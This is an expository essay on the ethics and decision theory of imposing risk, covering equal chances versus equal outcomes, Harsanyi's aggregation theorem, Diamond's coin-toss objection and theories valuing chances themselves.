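# Equal Chances and the Fairness of Imposing Risk

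## What are equal chances, and how do they differ from equal outcomes?

Governments often adopt policies, such as setting a speed limit or allowing the sale of raw milk, that may kill or injure people whom nobody can identify beforehand. Moral philosophers and welfare economists (economists who compare policies by their effects on people's well-being) disagree about what makes such a policy fair. Some hold that a risk is fair when everyone runs the same risk. Others care about how people end up, and think that a fair draw does little for whoever loses it. The modern debate goes back to two economists, John Harsanyi and Peter Diamond. In 1955 Harsanyi defended utilitarianism, the view that the best policy is the one with the greatest total well-being. In 1967 Diamond objected that it left no room for the fairness of tossing a coin.

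Much of the debate concerns three small examples. Ann and Bob are alike in every respect that matters morally, and someone is about to toss a fair coin. In Named, Ann lives and Bob dies however the coin lands. In Coin, the toss decides which one of them lives. In Together, it decides whether both live or both die. In the table, 1 means living and 0 means dying.

| Prospect | Person | Heads (probability ½) | Tails (probability ½) | Chance of living |
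|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named | Ann | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | Bob | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin | Ann | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| | Bob | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Together | Ann | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| | Bob | 1 | 0 | ½ |

Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, uses these three cases to set out the problem. Gajdos and Maurin (2004), in *Unequal Uncertainties and Uncertain Inequalities*, use the same three cases with incomes in place of lives, and credit them to Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler.

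The expected number of deaths (the average weighted by probability) is one in every case. Named and Coin each bring exactly one death, while Together brings none or two with equal probability, and ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1. Ann and Bob have equal chances in Coin and Together, where each has a half chance of living. Their chances are as unequal as they can be in Named, where one is certain to live and the other to die. Their outcomes are equal only in Together, where both live or both die. In Coin, as in Named, one always lives and the other dies.

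If Ann and Bob are guaranteed equal outcomes, they therefore also have equal chances, because having the same number in every column makes their rows identical. Coin shows that equal chances do not guarantee equal outcomes.

### Rows and columns

A prospect is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Bovens (2014), in *Evaluating risky prospects*, presents a society's prospect as a grid with a row for each person and a column for each state of the world, or way things may turn out. Each row is one person's prospect. In this setup, everyone agrees on the probabilities. Economists call this "risk", as in roulette, and use "uncertainty" for cases like a horse race, where the probabilities are not given (Mongin and Pivato, *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*).

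Expected utility is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For Ann in Coin it is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. Because the only values in the table are 1 and 0, a person's expected utility equals her chance of living. The two can differ in examples where lives also go better or worse in other ways.

We can judge a policy ex ante, by the chances people face before the coin lands, or ex post, by how people end up. On the grid, the ex ante evaluator first works along the rows to find what each person can expect, and then compares the people. The ex post evaluator starts with the possible states, working down the columns to assess how good each final distribution would be, and then averages over the states. Bovens thinks "ex post" is a poorly chosen name, since this evaluator also has to decide before the toss. Adler and Sanchirico (2006), in *Inequality and Uncertainty*, describe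 the choice as one between "the equality of prospects or the prospects for equality".

Both methods need a social welfare function, a rule that turns everyone's well-being into one ranking of policies. Adler's *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy* describes the utilitarian rule as adding up well-being numbers. Under this rule, starting with the rows gives the same result as starting with the columns, because the average of the sums equals the sum of the averages. All three prospects score 1 under either method.

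Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A prioritarian also adds up the numbers, but first applies to each one a function that rises more and more slowly. With the square root, for example, lifting someone from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the total, while lifting someone from 1 to 2 adds only about 0.41. The order of the calculation does matter here. A prioritarian who works down the columns ranks all three prospects equally, because each contains, on average, one person at 1 and one at 0. A prioritarian who works along the rows ranks Coin and Together above Named, because two half chances then count for more than one certainty and one zero chance.

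Voorhoeve (2015), in his *Introduction to the Symposium on Equality versus Priority*, distinguishes prioritarians from egalitarians. An egalitarian thinks it bad in itself, when and because it is unfair, that some people are worse off than others. A prioritarian thinks the moral value of a person's welfare depends only on that person's own level of welfare. The philosopher John Broome illustrates the difference with two prospects structured like Together and Coin. In one, Ann and Bob both get 1 or both get 2; in the other, one gets 1 and the other gets 2. Expected welfare is the same in both prospects. Broome argues that an egalitarian about outcomes should prefer the prospect without inequality, and that a prioritarian should be indifferent. Fleurbaey has replied that this test depends on disputed assumptions about how to evaluate risk.

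### Better for everyone, and better however things turn out

Ex ante Pareto is the principle that a policy is better overall if it gives everyone a better prospect. If a safer version of Together raised Ann's and Bob's chances of living from 50 to 60 per cent each, it would be better than both Together and Coin by this principle. The principle does not rank Named against Coin, because moving from Named to Coin halves Ann's chance of living and raises Bob's by the same amount. People usually pair it with a second principle, that two policies are equally good if each person's prospect is the same under both. By this second principle, Coin and Together are equally good.

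State dominance is the principle that if one policy's result is at least as good as another's however things turn out, the policy is at least as good. Stefánsson's *In defence of Pigou-Dalton for chances* adds the usual strict clause, that the policy is better if its result is also better in some state with positive probability. Named and Coin have identical results if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, Ann lives in Named and Bob lives in Coin, and an impartial judge will call those results equally good. By state dominance, Named and Coin are therefore equally good. State dominance does not rank Together against Coin, because Together has the better result on heads and the worse one on tails.

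State dominance with impartiality implies that Named is as good as Coin, and ex ante Pareto, with its companion principle for ties, implies that Coin is as good as Together. Anyone who accepts all these principles must therefore call the three prospects equally good. Ranking one above another requires either rejecting at least one of the principles or arguing that "Bob dies after a fair toss" and "Bob dies because someone picked Ann" are different outcomes that should not both be recorded as 0 in the table.

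Coin and Together differ in how the risks are correlated. Risks are correlated when they tend to strike people together, so that many are harmed or none. The correlation is perfect in Together and negative in Coin, where one person dies exactly when the other survives. Fleurbaey adds a fourth lottery between these two, in which Ann and Bob each depend on a separate coin. The probabilities of each number of deaths are as follows.

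| Prospect | No deaths | One death | Two deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Separate coins | ¼ | ½ | ¼ |
| Together | ½ | 0 | ½ |

The last three rows all give Ann and Bob a half chance each, so equal chances don't determine how many people will die at once. An evaluator who looks only at the number of deaths cannot distinguish Named from Coin. Bovens finds the same patterns in food safety. Contaminated milk may cause a rare outbreak with mass casualties, scattered individual deaths, or deaths almost entirely among the elderly. Bovens simplifies each case to three people and three equally likely states. Average expected utility is two-thirds in every case, so a utilitarian would be indifferent between them.

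### Three claims about equal chances

The ex ante egalitarian view can now take an exact form. First work out each person's expected utility. Then judge the policy by how those expected utilities are spread over people, so that, for a given total, a more equal spread is better. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, describes the view as one that keeps the Pareto principle and applies an aversion to inequality to individual expected utilities. One common formula is

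f(EU₁) + f(EU₂) + … + f(EUₙ),

where EU₁ is the first person's expected utility and f is a function of the slowly rising kind that prioritarians use. On this view Coin is better than Named, and Coin and Together are equally good. An ex post egalitarian instead finds Named and Coin equally good and Together better than both.

That is a ranking of prospects from better to worse. People who defend equal chances more often talk about fairness. The slogan that equal chances make a risk fair can mean different things, some much stronger than others.

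The comparative claim is that equal chances make a policy fairer than a similar policy with unequal chances. Someone who accepts it thinks Coin is fairer than Named, but may still think Coin is unfair to whoever dies. Otsuka and Voorhoeve defend this view in *Equality versus Priority*, arguing that a given inequality in how people end up is less unfair if everyone had a chance to be the better-off one. Stefánsson defends a similar claim about what is better. Two patients, Annabelle and Beatrice, need the only available kidney, and he holds that it is better to toss a coin for it than to give it to Annabelle. His principle also covers cases where chances can't be made fully equal. Ahmed has a 50 per cent chance of surviving the year and Bogart about 67 per cent, and a hospital, say, can add ten percentage points to either chance. The expected number of deaths is the same whoever gets the help.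 Stefánsson thinks Ahmed should get it, although his chance will still be lower than Bogart's.

A stronger claim, the sufficiency claim, is that equal chances are enough to make a policy fair. If everyone ran the same risk, nobody who loses has a complaint of unfairness, however unequal the result. On this claim, Coin and Together are both fair, and equally so. Peter Vallentyne's position comes close to this. Otsuka and Voorhoeve report that he proposes a view on which only inequalities in expected utility matter. They reject that view because they think unequal outcomes matter too.

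The permissibility claim is that equal chances make it permissible to adopt the policy. It does not follow from the sufficiency claim, because fairness is only one of the things that bear on what someone may do. Suppose a further option would let Ann and Bob both live for certain. Coin would still give them equal chances, and so would still be fair by the sufficiency claim, but one could deny that anybody may toss the coin. One could also think an unfair policy permissible because it saves far more lives. Stefánsson assumes for simplicity that we should choose what is better, which lets him move directly from ranking options to choosing one, but he notes that his argument does not need this assumption.

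### Equal in what?

So far Ann and Bob have been alike, so we didn't need to ask exactly what is equal. Now suppose Ann is 20 and would normally live 60 more years, to 80, while Bob is 70 and would normally live 15 more, to 85. Suppose also that we measure well-being in years of life, and that a policy exposes both of them to some risk of immediate death.

| What is equal | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
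| Probability of harm | 1% | 1% |
| Expected loss | 1% × 60 = 0.6 years | 4% × 15 = 0.6 years |
| Overall prospect | 80 − 0.6 + 5 (a benefit to Ann) = 84.4 years | 85 − 0.6 = 84.4 years |

With equal probabilities, Ann's expected loss is 0.6 years and Bob's is 0.15. To equalise the expected losses, the policy has to expose Bob to four times Ann's risk. Neither kind of equality takes account of what people gain from the policy or where they started. Equality of overall prospects includes both, and in this example it requires a benefit to Ann worth five years of life.

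The arithmetic follows Adler (2025), in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, who multiplies a change in someone's chance of survival by the years that person can still expect. Regulators have to decide whether to count those years. Adler reports that United States agencies put a single average value of about $10 million on each death they expect to prevent, so cutting a person's risk of death by one percentage point is worth about $100,000 whether that person is 20 or 80. Some scholars would rather value expected years of life, which would make the same cut worth four times as much for Ann as for Bob. Adler's earlier *Risk Equity* (2008) reviews approaches to fairness in risk that differ in a similar way. Some limit each individual's risk, some count years of life adjusted for health, and some measure inequality more inclusively.

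Writers who speak of equal probabilities tend to add a condition. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, describes a preference for balancing individual risks of death when other things, such as the benefits people receive, are equal. Stefánsson limits his principle to people who would fare equally well if they survived. The ex ante egalitarian formula needs no such condition, because expected utility already includes benefits and starting points, so it favours equal overall prospects. But anyone applying it must decide which years to count. If we count whole lives, as Adler does, Bob is five years ahead before the policy begins. If we count only from today, Bob has the worse prospect, because Ann has four times as many years to come.

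## Does Diamond's coin toss defeat Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism?

The classical utilitarians said little about why we should add up well-being. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, quotes Jeremy Bentham telling his readers to sum up the good and bad tendencies of an act, and finds no attempt in Bentham to justify the summing. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, argued for it by deriving a sum from assumptions about risk that most economists use every day. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, describe his result as the axiomatic basis of the widely used "utilitarian" approach to welfare analysis, though they worry that this approach overlooks who gains and who loses.

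### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's result, now known as the aggregation theorem, has three premises:

1. Expected utility theory correctly ranks prospects by how good they are for each person.
2. Expected utility theory also correctly ranks prospects by how good they are overall.
3. If a prospect is at least as good for everyone as another, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

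The third premise combines ex ante Pareto with its companion principle for ties. Harsanyi wrote about what individuals and society prefer, but many philosophers now restate his premises in terms of what is better.

Expected utility theory starts from conditions on how to rank prospects, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) list four in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. Any two prospects must be comparable. The ranking must be transitive: if one prospect is at least as good as Coin, say, and Coin is at least as good as another, then the first is at least as good as the other. It must be continuous, which rules out outcomes so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of them outweighs everything else. It must also satisfy independence: if one prospect is better than another, it stays better when we mix each with the same chance of some third prospect.

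A ranking that meets these conditions yields a utility scale. We can set the utility of Ann's worst outcome at 0 and that of her best at 1. If surviving with a serious injury is exactly as good for her as a 70 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, its utility is 0.7. One prospect is better for her than another exactly when its expected utility is higher.

The theorem concludes that the overall value W of any prospect p is a weighted sum of individual expected utilities,

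W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b,

where U₁(p) is the first person's expected utility, the weights a₁ to aₙ are positive, and b is a constant that makes no difference to the ranking. Nothing so far makes the weights equal. For that we need impartiality, the principle that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being.

The proof for two people is short. Let V(x, y) be the overall value of an outcome in which Ann's utility is x and Bob's is y, with V(0, 0) = 0.

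1. Compare two fair coin tosses. The first gives (x, y) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. The second gives (x, 0) on heads and (0, y) on tails. Ann has a half chance of x in both, and Bob has a half chance of y in both. By the third premise the tosses are equally good.
2. By the second premise, each toss is worth the average of its two outcomes. So ½V(x, y) + ½V(0, 0) = ½V(x, 0) + ½V(0, y), and therefore V(x, y) = V(x, 0) + V(0, y).
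3. For Ann, having x for certain is exactly as good as a chance x of 1 and otherwise 0, because that is what a utility of x means. Bob gets 0 either way. The two are therefore equally good overall, which gives V(x, 0) = x × V(1, 0). In the same way V(0, y) = y × V(0, 1).
4. Putting these together, V(x, y) = x × V(1, 0) + y × V(0, 1).

The two numbers V(1, 0) and V(0, 1) are the weights, and impartiality makes them equal. This is a shorter version of Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof, which uses apples and strawberries. The proof assumes that any outcome for Ann can be combined with any outcome for Bob, which they think is harmless because ethical theory can consider merely possible situations. It also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato show that if Ann and Bob differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, the three premises generally cannot all hold.

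If x and y are both 1, the two tosses in step 1 are Together and Coin. The proof therefore begins by treating it as irrelevant whether Ann and Bob live or die together.

### Do the utilities measure well-being?

The theorem adds up utilities, but utilitarianism adds up well-being. Amartya Sen, and later John Weymark, objected that nothing in the premises makes these the same. The 0.7 assigned to Ann's injury shows which gambles are as good for her as the injury, but it doesn't follow that she has 70 per cent of the well-being she would have had unhurt.

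Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the gap with two outcomes. In the first, two people have 5 units of well-being each. In the second, one has 10 and the other has none. Total well-being is 10 in both, so a utilitarian is indifferent. But if utility is the square root of well-being, the utilities add up to about 4.47 in the equal outcome and about 3.16 in the unequal one, so by the theorem the equal outcome is better. This prioritarian ranking is compatible with all of Harsanyi's premises.

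To reach utilitarianism, Harsanyi needs a further premise, known as Bernoulli's Hypothesis, that one prospect is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected well-being is at least as great. This is not obviously true, since it implies that a fair bet of double or nothing on all your well-being is just as good for you as keeping what you have. Even without this premise, the theorem establishes that if it is right to be cautious about risks to one's own well-being, then it is right to give priority to people who have less of it.

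Greaves thinks the objection is mostly about words. On her account, before decision theory, nobody had settled what it meant for one gain in well-being to be twice as large as another. The word "well-being" did not specify which of several scales to use, much as a box "twice the size" of another might have twice the length or twice the volume. Harsanyi was therefore free to pick the scale derived from gambles and ask whether utilitarianism is true on it. Mongin and Pivato are also fairly sympathetic to him. They point out that the objection shows only that the utilities derived from gambles might fail to measure well-being, and that some critics have inferred from this that they do fail.

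Hosoya (2023), in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, gives some support to the critics. He combines Harsanyi's theorem with a similar one for a scale that measures the strength of improvements, and proves that under seemingly mild conditions this scale must coincide with Harsanyi's. Since the ideas behind the two scales seem unrelated, he takes this as a sign that one of Harsanyi's axioms is much stronger than it looks.

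This dispute is about how to interpret the theorem's conclusion, but Diamond objects to one of its premises. Changing the scale does not remove his objection. With square roots, the living person still counts for 1 and the dead person for 0, so the total is 1 in both Named and Coin, whichever way the coin lands.

### The coin toss

Peter Diamond made his objection to Harsanyi in a two-page comment in 1967. Mongin and Pivato note that Robert Strotz had already used the same example, or something very close to it, in 1958 and 1961 to raise a paradox about just distributions of income. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, present the example as a government with one indivisible good and two identical citizens. The government can give the good to the first citizen outright, or choose between the two at random with equal probabilities. If the good is survival, the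 first policy is Named and the second is Coin. Diamond thought the second policy better because it gives the other citizen a "fair shake".

Harsanyi cannot agree with Diamond. Let A be the outcome in which Ann lives and Bob dies, and B the outcome in which Bob lives and Ann dies.

| Step | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B are equally good. | Impartiality |
| 2 | So "A on heads, A on tails" is as good as "A on heads, B on tails". | Independence |
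| 3 | The first of these is Named and the second is Coin. | Description of the cases |
| 4 | So Named is as good as Coin. | Steps 1 to 3 |

Diamond accepts the first step, since he is not biased towards Ann, and the third only describes the cases. He denies the conclusion, so he has to reject the second step, and with it independence as a condition on how good prospects are for society. Writers who work with states of the world make the same point with the sure-thing principle, under which we ignore any state in which two options have the same result. Named and Coin have the same result on heads, so we compare them only on tails, where one saves Ann and the other saves Bob.

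Independence is quite plausible when a person is choosing for herself. Epstein and Segal imagine someone who is indifferent between a bottle of red wine and a steak. She might well prefer some of each to either alone, because they go together. But if a coin decides which one she gets, she will never have both, so she has no obvious reason to prefer the toss to the wine or the steak. Harsanyi applies the same reasoning to society. Since heads and tails exclude each other, he sees no reason why what would have happened on heads should matter if the coin lands tails.

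One answer is that Ann and Bob are in competition, so Bob can complain in Named that he never had a chance. If Ann tosses a coin between two prizes for herself, such as the wine and the steak, nobody loses and nobody can complain of unfair treatment. Epstein and Segal build this difference into the axiom they use in place of independence. Under their axiom, a toss between two equally good policies is better than either one, but only if at least one person prefers the first policy and at least one prefers the second. If everyone is indifferent between the policies, fairness isn't at issue.

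This makes Diamond's position coherent, but it requires giving up more than a technical axiom. As Mongin and Pivato observe, Named and Coin are equally good even if we assume only state dominance and impartiality, which are weaker than expected utility theory. Suppose that arranging the toss shortens the survivor's life by one day. If Coin is better than Named by some definite margin, a small enough loss will not reverse the ranking, and we can assume that a day is small enough. Diamond would then choose the toss. Yet however the coin lands, the result will be one death and a slightly shortened life, whereas Named would have led to one death and a full life. Someone who shares his view can reply that giving Bob a chance is worth the lost day, but they must accept that a policy can be better overall even though its result is certain to be worse.

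We should also ask whether the preference for tossing comes from the side effects of lotteries. Epstein and Segal mention that lotteries leave officials less room for corruption and prejudice, and spare society from "playing God" with questions of life and death. A utilitarian can welcome all of this, since less corruption means better outcomes. The example counts against Harsanyi only if Coin still seems better once we stipulate that nobody is corrupt or distressed and that the two policies have no other effects. I suspect this is hard to imagine fully, and that the intuition weakens somewhat when we try.

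### Harsanyi's reply

Harsanyi answered in a 1975 paper, asking in its title whether welfare economists have "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality", meaning the rationality of expected utility theory. He thought they had none. In his view, people may be as careless as they like with their own affairs, but someone who acts on behalf of others should, if anything, meet higher standards. In *Bayesian decision theory*, Harsanyi (1978) still calls the postulates of expected utility theory, including the sure-thing principle, absolutely inescapable for policy decisions.

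Sen replied that this begs the question. Everyone can agree that officials should be highly rational, but the dispute is over whether rationality requires independence when people's interests conflict, and the coin toss is one of the cases we would use to decide that. Mark Machina later imagined a mother who has one present for two children and would rather draw lots than give it directly to either child. He thought her preference rationally defensible, although expected utility theory cannot account for it if the outcomes record only who gets the present.

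I think Sen is right about this exchange. Harsanyi's remark about acting for others may even count against him, because people who act for others also have a duty to treat them fairly, and they have no such duty when they gamble with their own money. Sen had not always sided with Diamond, however. Mongin and Pivato recall that he first pointed out that the example tacitly assumes we can compare how well off Ann and Bob are, whereas adding up utilities requires only that we can compare their gains and losses. In Named and Coin the assumption is harmless, since Ann and Bob are alike in every relevant way.

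Harsanyi's second, deeper reply was that even if random selection is valuable, nature has already provided it. Nobody chose to be born as Ann or as Bob, and he asked why a lottery run by officials should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". His impartial-observer theorem is a formal version of this idea, in which an observer judges policies as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. The observer's chance of surviving is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½ under Named and ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½ under Coin, so the observer has no reason to prefer either policy.

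Mongin and Pivato report that Simon Grant and colleagues answered in 2010 by distinguishing lotteries over who you are from lotteries over what happens to people. An observer can reasonably care which kind she faces, and if she does, she can adopt the ex ante egalitarian formula, under which Coin is better than Named. Harsanyi's argument works only if the two kinds of lottery are interchangeable, and someone who agrees with Diamond will deny that they are.

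The appeal to nature may also imply that nepotism is fair. Suppose an official saves Ann rather than Bob because she is his cousin. Before anyone was born, Bob had as good a chance as Ann of being the cousin. If that were enough, the official would have treated Bob fairly. Harsanyi could still object to nepotism because of its effects on a society that tolerates it, but he could not say that this choice wronged Bob by denying him a chance.

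Harsanyi's own examples are more persuasive. In one of them, a government could use genetic engineering to reallocate people's genes at random. Hardly anyone thinks this would be an improvement. Epstein and Segal agree about the case but draw a different lesson from it. If birth was already a lottery, they say, a second one may add nothing and could even make things worse. They give the same reply to the related complaint that anyone who likes lotteries will want to keep tossing forever. But their model does not settle when the relevant history begins, and whether the accidents of birth count as Bob's fair chance is a moral question.

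### How far the objection reaches

Suppose Diamond is right, and that the numbers 1 and 0 record everything relevant about how Ann and Bob end up, including any unfairness in how they were treated. Then the second premise of the aggregation theorem is false, because independence fails for society. The proof fails at its second step, which assumes that a toss is worth the average of its outcomes. The first and third premises are unaffected. Diamond can still think that a policy which gives everyone a better prospect is better.

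Not every egalitarian will want to follow Diamond. According to Fleurbaey, Harsanyi's theorem forces anyone who cares about how well-being is distributed to give up either expected utility theory for society or the Pareto principle. Diamond gives up the first. Egalitarians who give up the second can keep the premise he rejects, and they have no reason to rank Coin above Named. The theorem is therefore useful even to people who think its conclusion is false, because they can use it to see what they must give up to reject that conclusion.

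If Coin is better than Named, it is also a mistake to rank risky policies by the expected sum of well-being, since that ranks them equally. Utilitarianism about outcomes that are certain could still be true. Harsanyi had another argument for adding up well-being, the separability theorem, which does not use probabilities, so the coin toss is no objection to it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that he regarded his case for utilitarianism as refuted only if all three of his theorems failed to support it.

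If we reject independence, we still have to choose a replacement, and Epstein and Segal's quadratic formula is one of several candidates. The example also does not show that equal chances are enough to make a policy fair or permissible, because it compares Coin only with a policy that gives Bob no chance, and neither policy could have saved both people.

The example also doesn't show how much a fair chance is worth. A person might toss the coin only to break ties, when two policies are otherwise exactly equal. She would agree with Diamond that Coin is better than Named, but she would pick Ann without a toss if that gave the survivor one more day to live. She would have to give up continuity as well as independence.

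## Can the value of a fair chance be counted as part of the outcome?

In his objection to Harsanyi, Diamond treats "Bob dies" as the same outcome in Named and in Coin. John Broome denies this in *Weighing Goods* (1991). In Named, Bob dies because someone passed him over, whereas if he dies in Coin, it is after losing a fair toss. If the first death is worse than the second, we can rank Coin above Named without giving up independence or any other part of expected utility theory.

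Suppose the unfairness of being passed over makes Bob's outcome worse by 0.1. Named then gives Ann 1 and Bob −0.1, a total of 0.9 however the coin lands, while Coin still gives a total of 1. Coin is now better by both state dominance and Harsanyi's sum. The toss that shortens the survivor's life by one day is also certain to lead to a better result than Named, as long as a day of life is worth less than 0.1.

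The distinction is an ordinary one. Most of us would distinguish money someone earned from money she stole, even if the amounts were equal. Fleurbaey is wary of building a general concern about distribution into individual utilities, but he thinks lottery fairness is different, because whether Bob had a chance of winning is a fact about Bob personally.

### Which differences count?

If we may redescribe outcomes however we like, expected utility theory rules out nothing. We could include the whole prospect that led to an outcome in the description of that outcome. No two prospects would then share an outcome, so the sure-thing principle would never apply and nobody could violate it. Even an official who tosses a coin to choose between Ann and Bob when a copper coin is available, but picks Ann when the only coin available is silver, could claim to be consistent.

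Broome therefore says we should count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The coin's metal gives nobody a reason to prefer either outcome, so the official can't use it to tell them apart. But whether Bob had a fair chance does seem to give us such a reason.

This saves the theory from emptiness, but it means we have to decide what it is reasonable to care about before we can use the axioms to criticise anyone. Harsanyi and Diamond disagree about exactly that, so independence cannot settle which of them is right. If only final well-being matters, "Bob dies" is one outcome whether or not Bob had a fair chance, and Diamond violates independence. He doesn't violate it if fair treatment matters too, because dying after a fair chance and dying without one are then different outcomes.

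Redescription doesn't help in every case. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Together, these preferences violate the sure-thing principle. One could reply that winning nothing is a worse outcome for someone who turned down a certain million, because she will regret it. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) points out that we can imagine a person who has both preferences but cares only about money. The reply would misdescribe her. Redescription suits Diamond's case better, because his reason for tossing the coin is that Bob should have a chance.

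Harsanyi's premises can all be kept, though, only if the unfairness is bad for Bob and not just bad overall. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Ann's cousin or Bob's cousin will be the official on duty, and each official would save their own cousin. Ann and Bob each have a half chance of being saved, as in Coin, but whoever dies will die because of nepotism. If the nepotism harms neither of them, this prospect and Coin are equally good for both. Harsanyi's third premise then implies that the two prospects are equally good overall. Someone who thinks the nepotism makes things worse without making them worse for anybody has to reject that premise.

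The size of the harm also needs to be explained. If Bob had a 40 per cent chance, he has presumably suffered less unfairness than if he had none. Trautmann (2009) offers one measure, in which people judge the fairness of a process by comparing their expected payoffs, and uses it to accommodate a preference for tossing coins within expected utility theory.

But if the badness of an outcome depends on the chances that preceded it, expected utility theory is harder to apply. The theory usually finds the value of an outcome by combining it freely with others, which includes imagining that someone gets it for certain. Nobody can be certain to get "Bob dies after losing a fair toss", because a toss that Bob is certain to lose isn't fair. Nor can we combine "Bob dies after losing a fair toss to Ann" with an outcome in which Ann dies too, although the proof of Harsanyi's theorem relied on the assumption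 that any outcome for Ann can go with any outcome for Bob. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a version of decision theory that doesn't need such combinations. It assigns values to propositions, such as "Bob has a half chance of living".

### How averse to inequality must a planner be?

Suppose an impartial planner has $100 that she can't divide. She can give it to Ann, give it to Bob, or toss a fair coin to decide who gets it. She thinks giving it to Ann would be just as good as giving it to Bob. Leaving aside the problem of description for now, what must anyone who prefers the toss think about risk and inequality?

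Two amounts determine the answer. The first, c, is the certainty equivalent of a half chance of the $100, which is the sure sum that is exactly as good for Ann as that chance. Suppose that Ann and Bob have the same attitude to risk, so that c is the same for both. The second, e, is the equally distributed equivalent (some writers call it the "equality equivalent") of giving one of them the $100 outright. It is the sum that, if both had it, would be exactly as good overall as one having $100 and the other nothing.

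The toss is better than giving the money outright exactly when e is less than c. The proof needs only ex ante Pareto and its companion principle for ties:

1. The toss is as good for Ann as having c for sure, and the same goes for Bob. So the toss is as good overall as giving each of them c.
2. By definition, giving one of them the $100 is as good overall as giving each of them e.
3. Giving each of them more is better than giving each of them less. So the toss is better if c is greater than e, worse if c is smaller, and equally good if the two are the same.

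In other words, the planner must be more averse to inequality than Ann and Bob are to risk. Some illustrative figures:

| Ann's and Bob's attitude to risk | Planner's attitude to inequality | c | e | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Averse | $50 | $40 | Toss |
| Averse | Neutral | $35 | $50 | Give outright |
| Averse | Equally averse | $25 | $25 | Neither |

The last row always describes Harsanyi's utilitarian. Suppose that the utility of money is its square root for both people. A half chance of $100 then has an expected utility of ½ × 10 = 5, which is the utility of $25, so c is $25. If one person has $100 and the other has nothing, their utilities add up to 10, the same total as if each had $25, so e is also $25. A utilitarian can therefore strongly dislike unequal incomes, but only as much as people dislike risking their own income.

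An ex ante egalitarian is also averse to inequality in people's expected utilities. Suppose she takes the square root of each person's expected utility before adding. Giving one person $100 and the other nothing then scores about 3.16, the same as giving each of them $6.25. The toss is equivalent to giving each of them $25, so she prefers it.

If Ann and Bob differ in their attitudes to risk, the toss is still better when e is below both their certainty equivalents, and worse when e is above both. When e is between them, whether the toss is better depends on how the planner combines their interests.

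### Could chances themselves be goods?

We have assumed so far that a half chance of a good has half the utility of the good itself. Rival theories of risk drop this assumption, so on those theories a planner who simply adds up the value of people's prospects might have a reason to toss a coin.

The best-known rival is rank-dependent utility, which the philosopher Lara Buchak has defended. It values a gamble by starting from the worst possible outcome and adding each possible improvement on it, multiplied by a weight that depends on the improvement's probability. For someone averse to risk as such, the weight is smaller than the probability. It might be the probability squared, for example. This explains the Allais preferences rather well, but it lowers the value of coin tosses. Suppose Ann and Bob need the same kidney, which is worth 1 to whoever gets it. If we square the probability, a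 half chance is worth ¼ to each of them, so the toss produces a total of ½, while giving the kidney to either of them outright produces 1.

A planner who cares enough about inequality might toss anyway. But the egalitarian who took square roots above would now be indifferent, because √¼ + √¼ = 1 and √1 + √0 = 1. She would prefer the toss only if she were more averse to inequality, and it's hard to see why her aversion should always exceed Ann's and Bob's aversion to risk. Buchak suggests that a planner who doesn't know people's attitudes to risk should choose for them as the most cautious reasonable person would. If the planner is equally cautious about people's risks and about inequality, e and c are the same, and the toss has no advantage.

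Two other ways of using the theory also fail. If the planner applies it to prospects for society as a whole, she will satisfy state dominance, and an impartial planner who satisfies state dominance can't prefer the toss. The other way is to assume, as some psychologists do, that people give extra weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. A planner who used those weights might draw lots among three patients but give something up to avoid a toss between two.

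Chance-sensitive utility is a more promising theory. It extends Jeffrey's approach by letting a chance of a good have its own value, which need not be proportional to the probability. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* (2025), suggest that the chances of many goods have diminishing marginal value, as money does, so going from no chance to a half chance is worth more than going from a half chance to certainty. If a half chance of the kidney is worth 0.6 each to Ann and Bob, the toss produces a total of 1.2, compared with 1 for giving the kidney to either of them outright. The planner can therefore favor the toss without being averse to inequality, as long as she does not prefer inequality.

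The behaviour of people who bet gives this idea some independent support. Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or green in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or green" than on "red or green". In each case they choose the bet whose chance they know. The chance of red is one-third, while the chance of black could be anything from zero to two-thirds. Betting on red makes sense if a one-third chance is worth more than the average value of no chance and a two-thirds chance. In the same way, a half chance for both patients can be worth more than no chance for one and certainty for the other.

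A single assumption about chances thus accounts for both Ellsberg's bets and Diamond's toss, which rank-dependent utility can't do. But the assumption doesn't always favour equal chances. Suppose a chance p is worth √p to Ann and p to Bob. An even toss is then worth about 0.71 + 0.5 = 1.21. Giving Ann a quarter chance and Bob three-quarters is worth 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25, so a utilitarian would prefer it. In practice, the utilitarian could hardly ever measure such differences, and an equal lottery is a sensible default when she can't.

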